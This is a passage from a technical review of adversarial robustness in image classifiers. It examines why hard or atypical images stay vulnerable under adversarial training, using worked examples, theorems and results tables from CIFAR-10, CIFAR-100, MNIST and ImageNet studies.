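An undefended classifier usually has almost no robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so there is little room for a gap between easy and hard images. Scionis and colleagues did not test undefended models, but two of their CIFAR-10 models were trained only against attacks that alter a limited number of pixels. Under AutoAttack in the l-infinity norm at 8/255, neither model classified any of the 1,000 test images correctly, so there was no gap between easy and hard images, however they are split.

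More generally, if overall robust accuracy is r, the gap between two equal halves satisfies

$$\text{gap} \le 2\min(r,\,1-r)$$

because neither half can have a robust accuracy below 0% or above 100%. At r = 0 the gap must be zero, while at r = 50% it can be as large as 100 points. When training raises a model from zero to 50%, any gap that appears comes from the easy half rising more than the hard half. The hard half can't have fallen, since it started at zero.

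This doesn't mean adversarial training helps easy images disproportionately. Suppose an undefended model has margins (in units of 1/255) of 0.4, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 on four easy images and 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on four hard ones, and adversarial training multiplies every margin by ten.

| Budget | Undefended: easy, hard | Gap | Adversarially trained: easy, hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8/255 | 3 of 4, 1 of 4 | 50 points | 4 of 4, 3 of 4 | 25 points |
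| 8/255 | 0 of 4, 0 of 4 | 0 points | 3 of 4, 1 of 4 | 50 points |

If adversarial training makes every image's margin ten times larger, the relative margins of any two images stay the same, but the gap between easy and hard examples changes at a fixed perturbation budget. In this example, training appears to create a gap of 50 points at 8/255, while at 0.8/255 it halves the gap. Comparing the models at budgets where their overall robust accuracy is equal removes this effect. The undefended model at 0.8/255 and the trained model at 8/255 both have 50% robust accuracy and a gap of 50 points.

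Another reason adversarial training can widen the gap on clean images is that the network makes more mistakes. For the large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, which raised the largest possible gap from 9.6 to 25.4 points. The actual gap depends on which images the network newly got wrong.

Bosman and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on real margins. They found that adversarial training significantly improved the distribution of critical ε in most cases, on both training and test images. Most of the resulting distributions were not log-normal. Multiplying log-normal margins by a constant leaves them log-normal, so if the margins were log-normal before adversarial training, they can't all have grown by the same factor, as they did in the example.

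We can't tell from a departure from the log-normal shape whether the hard images gained more or less than their share. The departure could also be partly a measurement problem, because the computation needed for verification limited the precision of the distributions for some networks trained on CIFAR and on German traffic signs. The distributions also don't track individual images, so an image could move from the fragile end to the robust end without visibly changing the distribution's shape.

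No published study appears to rank examples by an independent measure of difficulty and report robust accuracy for each half or quantile, both before and after adversarial training. The closest result is accuracy on Xu and colleagues' atypical examples, although their groups come from the ends of the ranking. Existing methods could fill this gap by plotting robust accuracy against perturbation size for each half, using both an undefended and an adversarially trained model.

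### Does a small group of images cause most failures?

At standard perturbation budgets, a small group of hard images cannot account for most of the robust error, even if the same images keep failing. At 55% robust accuracy, 45% of the images fail, so any group that accounts for 80% of those failures must contain at least 36% of the test set. In general, a group responsible for a share s of the failures contains at least s(1 − r) of all images, where r is the robust accuracy.

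The models that Scionis and colleagues tested show how large this minimum is in practice. Of the 12 CIFAR-10 models trained only against l-infinity attacks, 11 had a robust accuracy between 51.0% and 67.8% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the other had 0%. The robust accuracy of their ten ImageNet models ranged from 27.7% to 53.9% at 4/255. The table compares these with the large adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues on clean images.

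| Model and budget | Images that fail | Smallest group that could cause 80% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, no attack | 12.7% | 10% of images |
| Strongest CIFAR-10 model, 8/255 | 32.2% | 26% of images |
| Weakest of the 11 CIFAR-10 models, 8/255 | 49.0% | 39% of images |
| Strongest ImageNet model, 4/255 | 46.1% | 37% of images |
| Weakest ImageNet model, 4/255 | 72.3% | 58% of images |

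The group of examples a model fails on can be as small as a tenth of the test set only when the images are clean. The group is small when the perturbation budget is small or the model is very strong, and it grows with the budget.

For the strongest CIFAR-10 model, all the failures could in principle be in the hard half, which would leave the easy half with 100% robust accuracy and the hard half with about 36%. For the weakest ImageNet model, even if every hard image failed, 31% of the failures would still be in the easy half. A training method that helped only the hard images would therefore leave at least 31% of that model's robust error in place.

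## Why are some examples harder to protect than others?

An image is hard to protect if its margin stays small even after adversarial training. It may contain few patterns that survive an attack, the training set may hold too few images like it, or it may have no single correct label. More training images of the same kind should help if the image is rare, but not if such images lack patterns that survive an attack. No training method can reliably classify an image that could belong to either of two classes.

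### Distance to the decision boundary

An attack makes an example near the decision boundary harder to fit by a larger amount than an example far from it. Lee and colleagues proved this for logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its weighted sum into a probability. They measured difficulty by the size of the loss gradient with respect to the classifier's weights, which determines how strongly an example pulls on those weights during training. For a correctly classified example x at distance m from the boundary, this size is

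$$\|\nabla_w L\| = g(m)\,\|x\|,\qquad g(m) = 1-\sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where σ(m) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. An attack of size ε moves every example a distance ε towards the boundary. If the hard example starts at distance m_h and the easy one at a larger distance m_e, the theorem states that

$$g(m_h-\varepsilon)-g(m_e-\varepsilon) \;>\; g(m_h)-g(m_e)$$

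The theorem requires that the classifier classifies the hard example correctly before the attack, that ε is smaller than the average of the two distances, and that all inputs have almost the same length ‖x‖. With distances of 1 and 4 and an attack size of 0.5, the factor g changes as follows.

| Example | Distance | g before the attack | g after the attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 0.269 | 0.378 | 0.109 |
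| Easy | 4 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.011 |

The difference in g between the two examples, which is what the theorem compares, grows from 0.251 to 0.348. Ratios give the opposite result, because g rises by 40% for the hard example and 63% for the easy one. Differences are arguably the better measure here, because training adds up the gradients of all the examples.

The limit on ε is needed because g can't exceed 1. In this example, the difference peaks at 0.635 when the attack reaches 2.5, and the hard example is already on the wrong side of the boundary by then. Larger attacks raise g faster for the easy example, so the difference shrinks.

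Lee and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 networks they trained at budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8 (in units of 1/255). They compared the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images by their average error-vector norm, which approximates the size of the gradient. The norm stayed small for easy images at every budget but rose considerably for hard images as the budget grew. In the network trained at a budget of 8, attacked and clean versions of the hard images also differed more than those of the easy images.

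The theorem holds the classifier fixed and only adds an attack, whereas the experiment trained each network at its own budget. A hard example's larger gradient gives it more influence on training, which should move the boundary away from it, but the hard images still had large errors. Saying that these images are close to the boundary therefore doesn't explain why they stay close after training.

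### Missing robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial examples to patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation δ:

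$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose one strong input averages 1 for class +1 and −1 for the other class, while each of 100 weak inputs averages 0.1 and −0.1. Each input has independent noise with standard deviation 1, and the attacker can shift each input by 0.25. The attack reduces the strong input's average agreement with the label from 1 to 0.75, but reduces each weak input's from 0.1 to −0.15.

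| What the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The strong input | 84% | 77% |
| The average of the 100 weak inputs | 84% | 7% |

On clean data the two classifiers are equally good, so ordinary training has no reason to prefer the strong input.

Two experiments suggest that real image sets contain both kinds of feature. In one, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used. For each CIFAR-10 image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until the network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the original. They then trained a new network on these images without attacks, and it still had good robust accuracy on the normal test set. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the source, the new network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

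The other experiment tested whether a network can learn to classify normal images from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a randomly chosen wrong class, then perturbed it slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged and wrongly labelled. A network trained on them still did well on the original, correctly labelled test images. It could only have learned from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in normal images of those classes. Ilyas and colleagues note that adversarial examples can have other causes too.

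These definitions are averages over a whole distribution, so they don't explain why one image is harder to protect than another. Lee and colleagues also assume that a hard example has no robust features. In the example above, this would be an input whose strong value is always zero. A classifier that ignores the weak inputs can only guess, and one that relies on them is right 7% of the time under attack. Adversarial training could then fit such an image only by memorizing it.

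To test the assumption, they trained CIFAR-10 networks on the 10,000 hardest images alone and on the 10,000 easiest images alone.

| Training images | Ordinary training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

A network trained normally on the hardest images learned almost as much as one trained on the easiest, and it reached 77.60% accuracy on the test set. That accuracy would be unlikely if most of the hard images were mislabeled, so most of their labels are probably correct. But adversarial training on the same images gave robust accuracy no better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. This difference would be expected if the hard images contain many non-robust features and few robust ones.

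The experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that hard images have robust features, but ones that few other images share. If so, 10,000 hard images may be too few for adversarial training to learn those features. Testing this would take many more training images of the same hard kinds. Robust accuracy should rise with the added images if the features are rare and stay low if they are missing.

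### Too few similar training images

Learning to classify images robustly can take far more training data than learning to classify them at all. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple model with two classes. Each class is a cloud of points with d coordinates, scattered around a centre with the same Gaussian noise in every direction, and the two centres are exact opposites. With a suitable amount of noise, a single training example is enough for at most 1% error on clean data. For robustness to an l-infinity attack of constant size ε, the number of examples n needed satisfies

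$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

where c and c′ are constants. The number of examples needed therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates.

Noise in the classifier's weights cancels on clean data but not under attack. Suppose each example has 10,000 coordinates, which average +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with noise of standard deviation 5. The classifier's weights are the average of its training examples, after flipping the signs of those from the second class. The attacker can shift each coordinate by 0.25.

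| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 47% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With one training example, every weight is mostly noise. On a clean test point, this noise raises the total as often as it lowers it, so it largely cancels over 10,000 coordinates. The attack, however, moves the total by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so its effect grows as noise makes the weights larger. Averaging four examples halves the noise and nearly halves the attack's effect.

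Schmidt and colleagues proved that with too few examples, every learning algorithm has a robust error close to 50%, however much computation it uses. A few examples give only a rough estimate of where the centres of the two classes are. An attacker can shift points by the learner's best estimate of the centre, and the two classes then can't be told apart using those examples alone.

The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all −1 or +1. Rounding each attacked value to the nearer of the two undoes any attack that changes values by less than 1, so one example is again enough. They suggest this is why MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, is unusually easy to defend. According to *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affects robustness, later work found that the extra data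 needed also depends on the number of features and the distance between classes.

Schmidt and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on real images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted the training set fully even under attack, but had only 47% robust accuracy on the test set. They also trained networks on random subsets of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Clean accuracy needed far fewer training images to level off than robust accuracy did.

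These results concern whole datasets, but they suggest why rare kinds of image would be less robust. Suppose the example above describes one kind of image within a class, and each kind needs its own weights. A kind with four training images would then be almost perfectly robust, while a kind with one would be robust less than half the time, even though both have over 99.9% clean accuracy. Rarity could therefore create a robust accuracy gap between images that are equally easy to classify when clean. In practice the effect is probably smaller, because a network can reuse what it learned from common images to classify rare ones.

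### Distance from the training data

If rarity matters, robustness should be lower on test images that are unlike anything in the training set. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how unusual each test image was by its average distance to the five nearest training images. They compared a network's internal representations of the images, because distances between raw pixels reflect similarity poorly. They then attacked adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

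On all three datasets, the attack tended to succeed more often on images farther from the training data. The attack targeted only images that the network classified correctly, so errors on unperturbed images can't explain the trend. The trend also appeared when an ordinary network supplied the representations for measuring distance, so ranking the images didn't require the network under attack.

The attack they used was weaker than current ones. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on 37.9% of the correctly classified images, which implies a robust accuracy of about 54%, whereas AutoAttack later gave 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. If the attack missed more of the images near the training data than of those far from it, the true trend is flatter. The finding is also a correlation. An image that falls between two classes in a network's representation is probably both far from the training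 images and close to the decision boundary. It may therefore be fragile because it is ambiguous rather than because it is rare.

In a second experiment, Zhang, Chen and colleagues reduced the contrast of the MNIST test digits, turning black into dark grey and white into light grey, and also brightened some of them. The correct labels were still clear. They shrank the attack budget in proportion to the contrast, from 0.3 down to 0.21. In the table, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the brightest attacked background is calculated from their settings.

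| Contrast | Added brightness | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Brightest value the attack can give the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0 | 98.3% | 15.20% | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0 | 98.4% | 52.30% | 0.34 |
| 70% | 0 | 98.4% | 82.45% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 98.5% | 82.50% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 98.5% | 95.45% | 0.44 |
| 70% | 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 0.51 |

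Clean accuracy hardly changed, but robustness almost disappeared. Ambiguity can't be the cause, since a slightly grey 7 is still plainly a 7. A lack of robust features can't be the cause either, because the digit's shape is as visible as before.

A likely cause is that the network learned a rule that works only at the contrast it trained on. Schmidt and colleagues cite evidence that adversarially trained MNIST networks learn filters that ignore pixel values below a threshold. During training, the attack could raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, so a threshold of 0.3 would block it completely. The same threshold lets part of the attack through on a grey background, and the attack succeeded more often the further it could raise the background above 0.3.

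An image can therefore contain robust features that a network has not learned to use, and training on suitable images could fix that. But by the measure that Zhang, Chen and colleagues used, the changed digits were hardly any farther from the training data than the originals, even though the network lost almost all its robustness on them. The measure correlates with robustness among normal test images, but it is an unreliable guide to whether the training data covers an image.

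### Ambiguous images and wrong labels

Some images may be hard to protect because their correct class is unclear. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) shows a picture that looks like a cat but could be a dog seen from behind. Other images are clear but have the wrong label, so a network that correctly recognises the object is counted as wrong. This may be true of some of the training images with the highest losses. Even a clear, correctly labelled image could become ambiguous if a perturbation within the budget made it look like another class.

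In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that perturbations this small don't make classes overlap. In each of four datasets, they searched for the closest pair of training images with different labels. They measured distance in the l-infinity norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between classes |
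|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

The SVHN and ImageNet figures leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. Test images were at least as far from training images of other classes.

If any two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust to perturbations smaller than r by assigning each input to the class that contains the nearest point. Such a perturbation leaves an image closer to its own class than to any other, so the answer stays correct. For CIFAR-10, r could be as large as 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data.

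The proof assumes that the classifier knows every possible image of each class. A real classifier has only its training images, and a new image of a cat may be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite datasets rather than the full distributions, though they expect nearly identical images from different classes to be rare. So their result is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that a robust classifier can exist even if the training set is too small to learn it from.

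The distances between classes also reveal little about ambiguity. The l-infinity distance depends only on the pixel value that differs most, so two photographs are at least 0.212 apart if a single value differs by 54 out of 255. Almost any two photographs differ by that much, even if nobody could say what either shows. The distances don't reveal wrong labels either. If someone labels a dog as a cat, the nearest-point classifier will classify that photograph and everything around it as a cat, and will still count as perfectly robust.

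Zhang and Sun start from the opposite assumption, that some images have uncertain labels. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can achieve when the same input can belong to more than one class:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\max_k\, p(k \mid x)\right]$$

Here p(k | x) is the probability that input x belongs to class k. If images identical to a given one show a dog 80% of the time and a cat 20% of the time, the best answer is "dog", which is wrong 20% of the time.

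Requiring robustness increases this minimum, because each image's label has to hold for its whole neighbourhood. Zhang and Sun represent this by blurring each class's distribution over the permitted perturbations, and prove that blurring never reduces the Bayes error. No classifier can be robust on inputs near the resulting boundary. Subtracting the share of these inputs and the remaining label errors from 100% gives a ceiling on robust accuracy. On an artificial dataset whose distribution is known exactly, the ceiling was 85.72%, and a network they trained to be provably robust reached 84.24%.

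For CIFAR-10, they calculated a ceiling of 67.49% on robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. This is hard to reconcile with measured results. The strongest CIFAR-10 model that Scionis and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy of 67.8% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its robust accuracy at 2/255 can't be lower and is probably much higher, because the smaller budget allows only some of the same perturbations. AutoAttack can miss successful perturbations and the test used only 1,000 images, but the resulting errors would have to be large to explain the difference between the ceiling and the model's likely accuracy at 2/255.

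The estimate of the CIFAR-10 distribution is the more likely problem. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around each known image and adds the bumps together. With 3,072 values per image and only thousands of images, the estimate depends heavily on the width of the bumps. If they are too wide, classes that are separate in reality overlap in the estimate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had tried the same method on networks' internal representations and found it worked poorly with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

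The two theorems are compatible because one assumes that the classes are separate and the other that they may overlap. In reply to the separation argument, Zhang and Sun cite a relabelling project in which people disagreed about the labels of over a third of the CIFAR-10 images. That is good evidence that some images are uncertain, but an image counts towards that third even if only one person disagreed. The distances Yang and colleagues measured can't rule out overlap, since 50,000 images are far too few to show what lies within 8/255 of each one. Asking people to label the attacked images would be a more direct test.

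Ambiguity also matters less if a model only has to resist most perturbations rather than all. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that the accuracy limit for this weaker goal corresponds to the limit for full robustness within a much smaller neighbourhood.

Estimates differ on how much ambiguity limits robust accuracy on the hard half. Zhang and Sun put the Bayes error on clean images at 3.1% to 5.2% for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also prove that if a model has to be right about every label an image might have, the lowest possible robust error with ten classes is at least 10/9 of the Bayes error. That gives a minimum of 3.4% to 5.8%, which would be about 7% to 12% of the hard half if all of those failures were in it. If robust accuracy could not exceed 67.49%, however, up to 65% of the hard half would be impossible for any training method to protect.

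## What happens when a network is trained to fit the hard examples?

A large enough network can learn to classify almost every hard training image correctly under attack. This narrows the gap only if the network also becomes more robust on similar images it hasn't seen, and so far there is little evidence of that. Fitting hard images late in training also seems to make the network less robust on easier ones, although researchers disagree about which training images cause this.

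### Atypical images in CIFAR-100

Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a larger wide residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes. They used PGD training with a budget of 8/255 and tracked accuracy on atypical images in the training and test sets.

| Atypical images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training set, ResNet-18 | about 100% | about 80% |
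| Training set, wide network | about 100% | about 100% |
| Test set, both networks | climbs to about 40% | about 10% throughout |

Each atypical test image has a counterpart among the atypical training images, and the two usually look alike. Memorizing the training image helped networks recognise its test counterpart when that image was clean, but hardly ever when it was attacked.

Xu and colleagues say this happens because robustness needs more data, and each kind of atypical image has only one or a few training examples.

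In a separate ResNet-18 run, Xu and colleagues saved the network when its robust accuracy peaked and again later, when its clean accuracy peaked. By then it had fitted many more atypical images.

| Test images | Peak robust accuracy | Peak clean accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical, clean | 29.5% | 40.1% | +10.6 |
| Atypical, robust | 7.7% | 8.3% | +0.6 |
| Typical, clean | 90.6% | 88.3% | −2.3 |
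| Typical, robust | 59.0% | 51.0% | −8.0 |
| All, robust | 27.4% | 21.9% | −5.5 |

The network recognised about 11 more of every 100 atypical images without an attack, but almost no more under attack. The gap in robust accuracy between typical and atypical images narrowed from 51.3 to 42.7 points, almost entirely because the network became less robust on typical images.

The pattern was similar on 50 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255. Between the same two points, clean accuracy on atypical images rose from 41.5% to 44.7%, while robust accuracy went from 9.6% to 9.1%. On typical images, robust accuracy fell from 85.3% to 80.4%.

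All the figures for separate groups come from PGD. A stronger attack could only lower the 10% on atypical images, but it might change the size of the drop on typical images. On the whole CIFAR-100 test set, robust accuracy fell by 5.5 points under PGD but by only 3.4 points (from 23.6% to 20.2%) under AutoAttack.

### The cost to typical images

Xu and colleagues tested whether atypical images cause the loss of accuracy on typical ones by training networks on all the typical CIFAR-100 images plus none, 20% or all of the atypical ones. At the end of training, the ResNet-18 had the following accuracy on typical test images.

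| Atypical images in the training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 52% |
| All | 85% | 44% |

The adversarially trained network did better with fewer images, which is unusual. With ordinary training, clean accuracy on typical CIFAR-100 images was slightly higher when the atypical ones were included. Including atypical images in adversarial training did less harm on CIFAR-10, where just over 10% of the training images are atypical, compared with about 40% on CIFAR-100.

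Xu and colleagues suggest that some atypical images resemble another class, such as a plate that looks very much like an apple. A network that learns to call this image a plate under every permitted perturbation must treat a whole region of apple-like images as plates, whereas ordinary training only has to fit the single image.

As a check, they compared the network's internal representations of typical images from different classes. The average cosine distance between them fell from 0.66 when the training data included no atypical images to 0.59 when it included all of them, which suggests that the classes had moved closer together. However, the formula they print is for cosine similarity, and a fall in similarity would mean that the classes had moved apart. The formula is probably a mistake, because the same measure rises throughout ordinary training, as a distance between classes should.

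Accuracy on typical images dropped slightly towards the end of training even without the atypical images, so they aren't the only cause of the late decline. Stopping early also seems to help more than removing them. The network trained without them ended at 52% robust accuracy on typical images, while the separate run described above, which included all of them but had a different training schedule, peaked at 59.0%.

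### Removing hard images from CIFAR-10

Lee and colleagues tested the same idea on CIFAR-10 by removing either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest of the 50,000 training images.

| Training images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.56 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.49. The robust gain is small. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone could produce a difference of up to about 1.4 points between two separately tested models, and variation between training runs would add to that. The figures also cover the whole test set, so they don't show whether accuracy on hard test images rose or fell.

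The gain depended on the perturbation budget. Lee and colleagues also removed the hardest 10% of images at three budgets and measured robust accuracy under adaptive auto attack.

| Budget | PGD training: all images, hardest 10% removed | TRADES: all images, hardest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 51.80%, 52.56% | 54.08%, 54.64% |
| 4/255 | 71.96%, 72.64% | 73.50%, 73.32% |
| 2/255 | 83.04%, 82.70% | 84.29%, 83.69% |

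At 2/255, removing hard images slightly hurt results with both training methods. Even at 8/255, whether removal helped depended on the attack. For the PGD-trained network, it lowered robust accuracy under plain PGD from 56.44% to 56.18% but raised it under the stronger attack.

Removing the hard examples helps more when training runs long enough for robust overfitting to occur. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues either removed the 5,000 hardest images or gave them random labels, and measured accuracy at the end of training.

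| The 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kept with their own labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Given random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

The network trained on all the images had overfitted, since its 46.07% accuracy is well below the 51.80% in the earlier comparison. Removing the hardest 10% of images raised accuracy by 2.74 points, compared with 0.76 points in the earlier comparison, where the baseline had not overfitted in this way. Early stopping may therefore provide much of the benefit of removing hard images.

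Replacing the correct labels of these images with random ones lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points but robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. The correct labels therefore helped robustness hardly more than random ones did.

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, a network trained only on the 10,000 hardest images had robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. At smaller budgets, the network did learn something from the same images.

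| Training and test budget | 10,000 easiest: robust accuracy | 10,000 hardest: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 62.00% | 22.54% |
| 4/255 | 51.51% | 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 39.56% | 8.68% |

With a perturbation budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was more than twice chance. Hard images must therefore contain some features that withstand small perturbations, even if those features fail at 4/255, so whether a hard image has "no robust features" depends on the budget.

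### A model with a memorization feature

Lee and colleagues built a simple mathematical model to explain why hard images would lower robustness. It has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and three kinds of input. The table gives the average value of each input. The model adds noise with standard deviation 1 to every value except the zeros.

| Input | Normal example | Hard example in training | Hard example in testing |
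|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature | ηy | 0 | 0 |
| Each of many non-robust features | βηy | βηy | βηy |
| Memorization feature | 0 | ηy | βηy |

In this model, the attacker can shift every input by ε, where βη < ε < η, so an attack can reverse the non-robust features but not the robust one. The memorization feature represents whatever lets a network recognise a particular training image. It is strong enough to withstand the attack on training images but too weak to do so on new ones.

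Adversarial training gives the non-robust features no weight. With m normal and n hard examples, it weights the robust feature in proportion to m and the memorization feature in proportion to n. Lee and colleagues prove two theorems about what happens as n grows:

- on normal test examples, both clean and robust accuracy fall;
- on hard test examples, clean accuracy rises but robust accuracy falls.

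Both proofs need the classifier to have a bias b other than zero, a constant it adds to the weighted sum before taking the sign. For normal test examples, robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\Phi(\eta-\varepsilon+g)+\Phi(\eta-\varepsilon-g)\right],\qquad g = \frac{b\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}{m}$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Adding hard examples shrinks the weight on the robust feature, so the bias counts for more and pushes the classifier towards one class. The next table uses η = 2, βη = 0.5, ε = 1 and b = 0.5.

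| Share of hard examples in training | Normal: robust accuracy | Hard: clean accuracy | Hard: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 20% | 81.1% | 52.7% | 47.3% |
| 50% | 78.6% | 65.2% | 34.8% |

A classifier trained without hard examples has learned nothing that helps it classify them, so its bias determines its answer and it is right half the time. Once hard examples are added to training, it starts to use the memorization feature. This raises its clean accuracy but lowers its robust accuracy, because an attacker can reverse that feature. Clean accuracy on atypical images in CIFAR-100 rose in a similar way, but robust accuracy there stayed about level.

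The predicted harm to normal examples is much less convincing. If b is zero, so is g, and n drops out of the formula. Robust accuracy on normal examples is then 84.1% here, however many hard examples the training set contains. The two classes are mirror images of each other, so nothing in training pushes the classifier toward a bias. Even with a bias, robust accuracy on normal examples falls by only 0.1 points when a fifth of the examples are hard. Xu and colleagues measured an eight-point loss on typical images, which needs another explanation. One possibility is that some hard images resemble the wrong class, which this model leaves out.

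### How much of the 0% comes from the selection?

The main evidence for a memorization feature comes from held-out images. Lee and colleagues removed the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images, trained a network adversarially on the other 45,000, and then attacked it on the removed images, where its robust accuracy was 0%. A network trained on all 50,000 images reached up to 100% on the same 5,000. A network did well on the 5,000 easiest images even without training on them.

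The choice of images explains much of the 0%. A network had misclassified these images most often even while training on them, so a network that never trains on them will probably misclassify most of them even without an attack.

For adversarially trained networks, the comparison gives only accuracy under attack, so it can't separate images that the network gets wrong only when attacked from images that it gets wrong even without an attack. For example, if clean accuracy on the held-out images was 4% and a quarter of the correct answers stayed correct under attack, as among the atypical images in CIFAR-100, robust accuracy would be 1%.

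The rise to 100% after training has a similar weakness. Any image that a network gets wrong until the learning rate drops and then fits will show this rise. The network may have memorized the image, but the image may also have a robust feature that too few other training images share. The mathematical model can't be used to choose between these explanations either, because it assumes that hard examples have low robust accuracy in testing.

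The experiments that removed hard images or trained only on them provide better evidence, because Lee and colleagues tested on the normal test set, which they had not sorted by difficulty. The CIFAR-100 result also avoids most of the problem, because Xu and colleagues chose atypical images using ordinary training and reported clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy. A fairer version of the held-out test would choose the images by a score from other networks, such as the C-score, and report both clean and robust accuracy.

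### Training only on the hardest images

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, also blame hard images for robust overfitting. They score each training image by its average loss under attack over all epochs of training. Its difficulty is the share of training images with a lower average, with ties counting half:

$$d(x) = \Pr\left[\bar L(x) > \bar L(\tilde x)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\left[\bar L(x) = \bar L(\tilde x)\right]$$

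where x̃ is a random image from the training set. The hardest images score close to 1 and the easiest close to 0. According to Liu and colleagues, the ranking depends mainly on the image and the attack, while the network's architecture and the length of training make little difference.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 8/255 on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images. Robust overfitting occurred with the random images but not with the easiest. With the hardest images, robust test accuracy stayed close to chance. Extending training to 600 epochs did not change this, so the failure was not caused by stopping too soon. Changing the optimiser or the learning rate did not help either.

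Liu and colleagues confirmed the result of Lee and colleagues and ruled out class imbalance as an explanation for it. Lee and colleagues' hard group had a very uneven mix of classes, whereas Liu and colleagues took 1,000 images from each class.

They also proved a theorem for logistic regression. Each example belongs to one of K kinds, and kind k has its two class centres at a distance r_k on either side of the midpoint, so a small r_k means a hard kind. The classifier trains on examples of a single kind, l, with far more input dimensions than examples. For an attack of Euclidean size ε, its robust error over all the kinds is, with high probability,

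$$R(r_l,\varepsilon)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, Q\big(r_k\, g(r_l)-\varepsilon\big)$$

where p_k is the share of kind k and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The factor g(r_l) is the cosine of the angle between the direction that the classifier has learned and the true direction between the class centres. It is larger when the training examples are easier, because noise then distorts the learned direction less.

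Suppose all the test examples have r = 2, and that g is 0.9 after training on easy examples and 0.5 after training on hard ones.

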